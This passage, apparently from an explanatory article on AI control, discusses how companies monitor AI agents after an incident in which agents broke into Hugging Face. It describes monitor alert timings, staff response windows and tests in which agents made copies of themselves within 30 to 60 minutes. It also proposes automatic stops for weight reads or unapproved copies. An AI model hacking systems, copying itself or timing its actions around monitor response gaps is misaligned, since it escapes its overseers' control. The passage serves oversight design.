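Companies have advantages over a model that they wouldn't have over a spy. They can record everything it does, read much of its written reasoning, rerun an incident with one detail changed and stop thousands of agents at once. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the attack, so a future incident may be harder to recognise. Some agents also declined to join the attack. Companies can encourage such refusals in training but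 can't count on them.

Response speed is the clearest gap a later draft could fill. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Each copy in Air's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could make one or two before anyone had to act. OpenAI is working on ways to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. A standard could require an automatic stop for any attempt to read weights or start an unapproved copy, and people could then decide whether to let the work resume. For a research model, a false alarm would waste some computing time.
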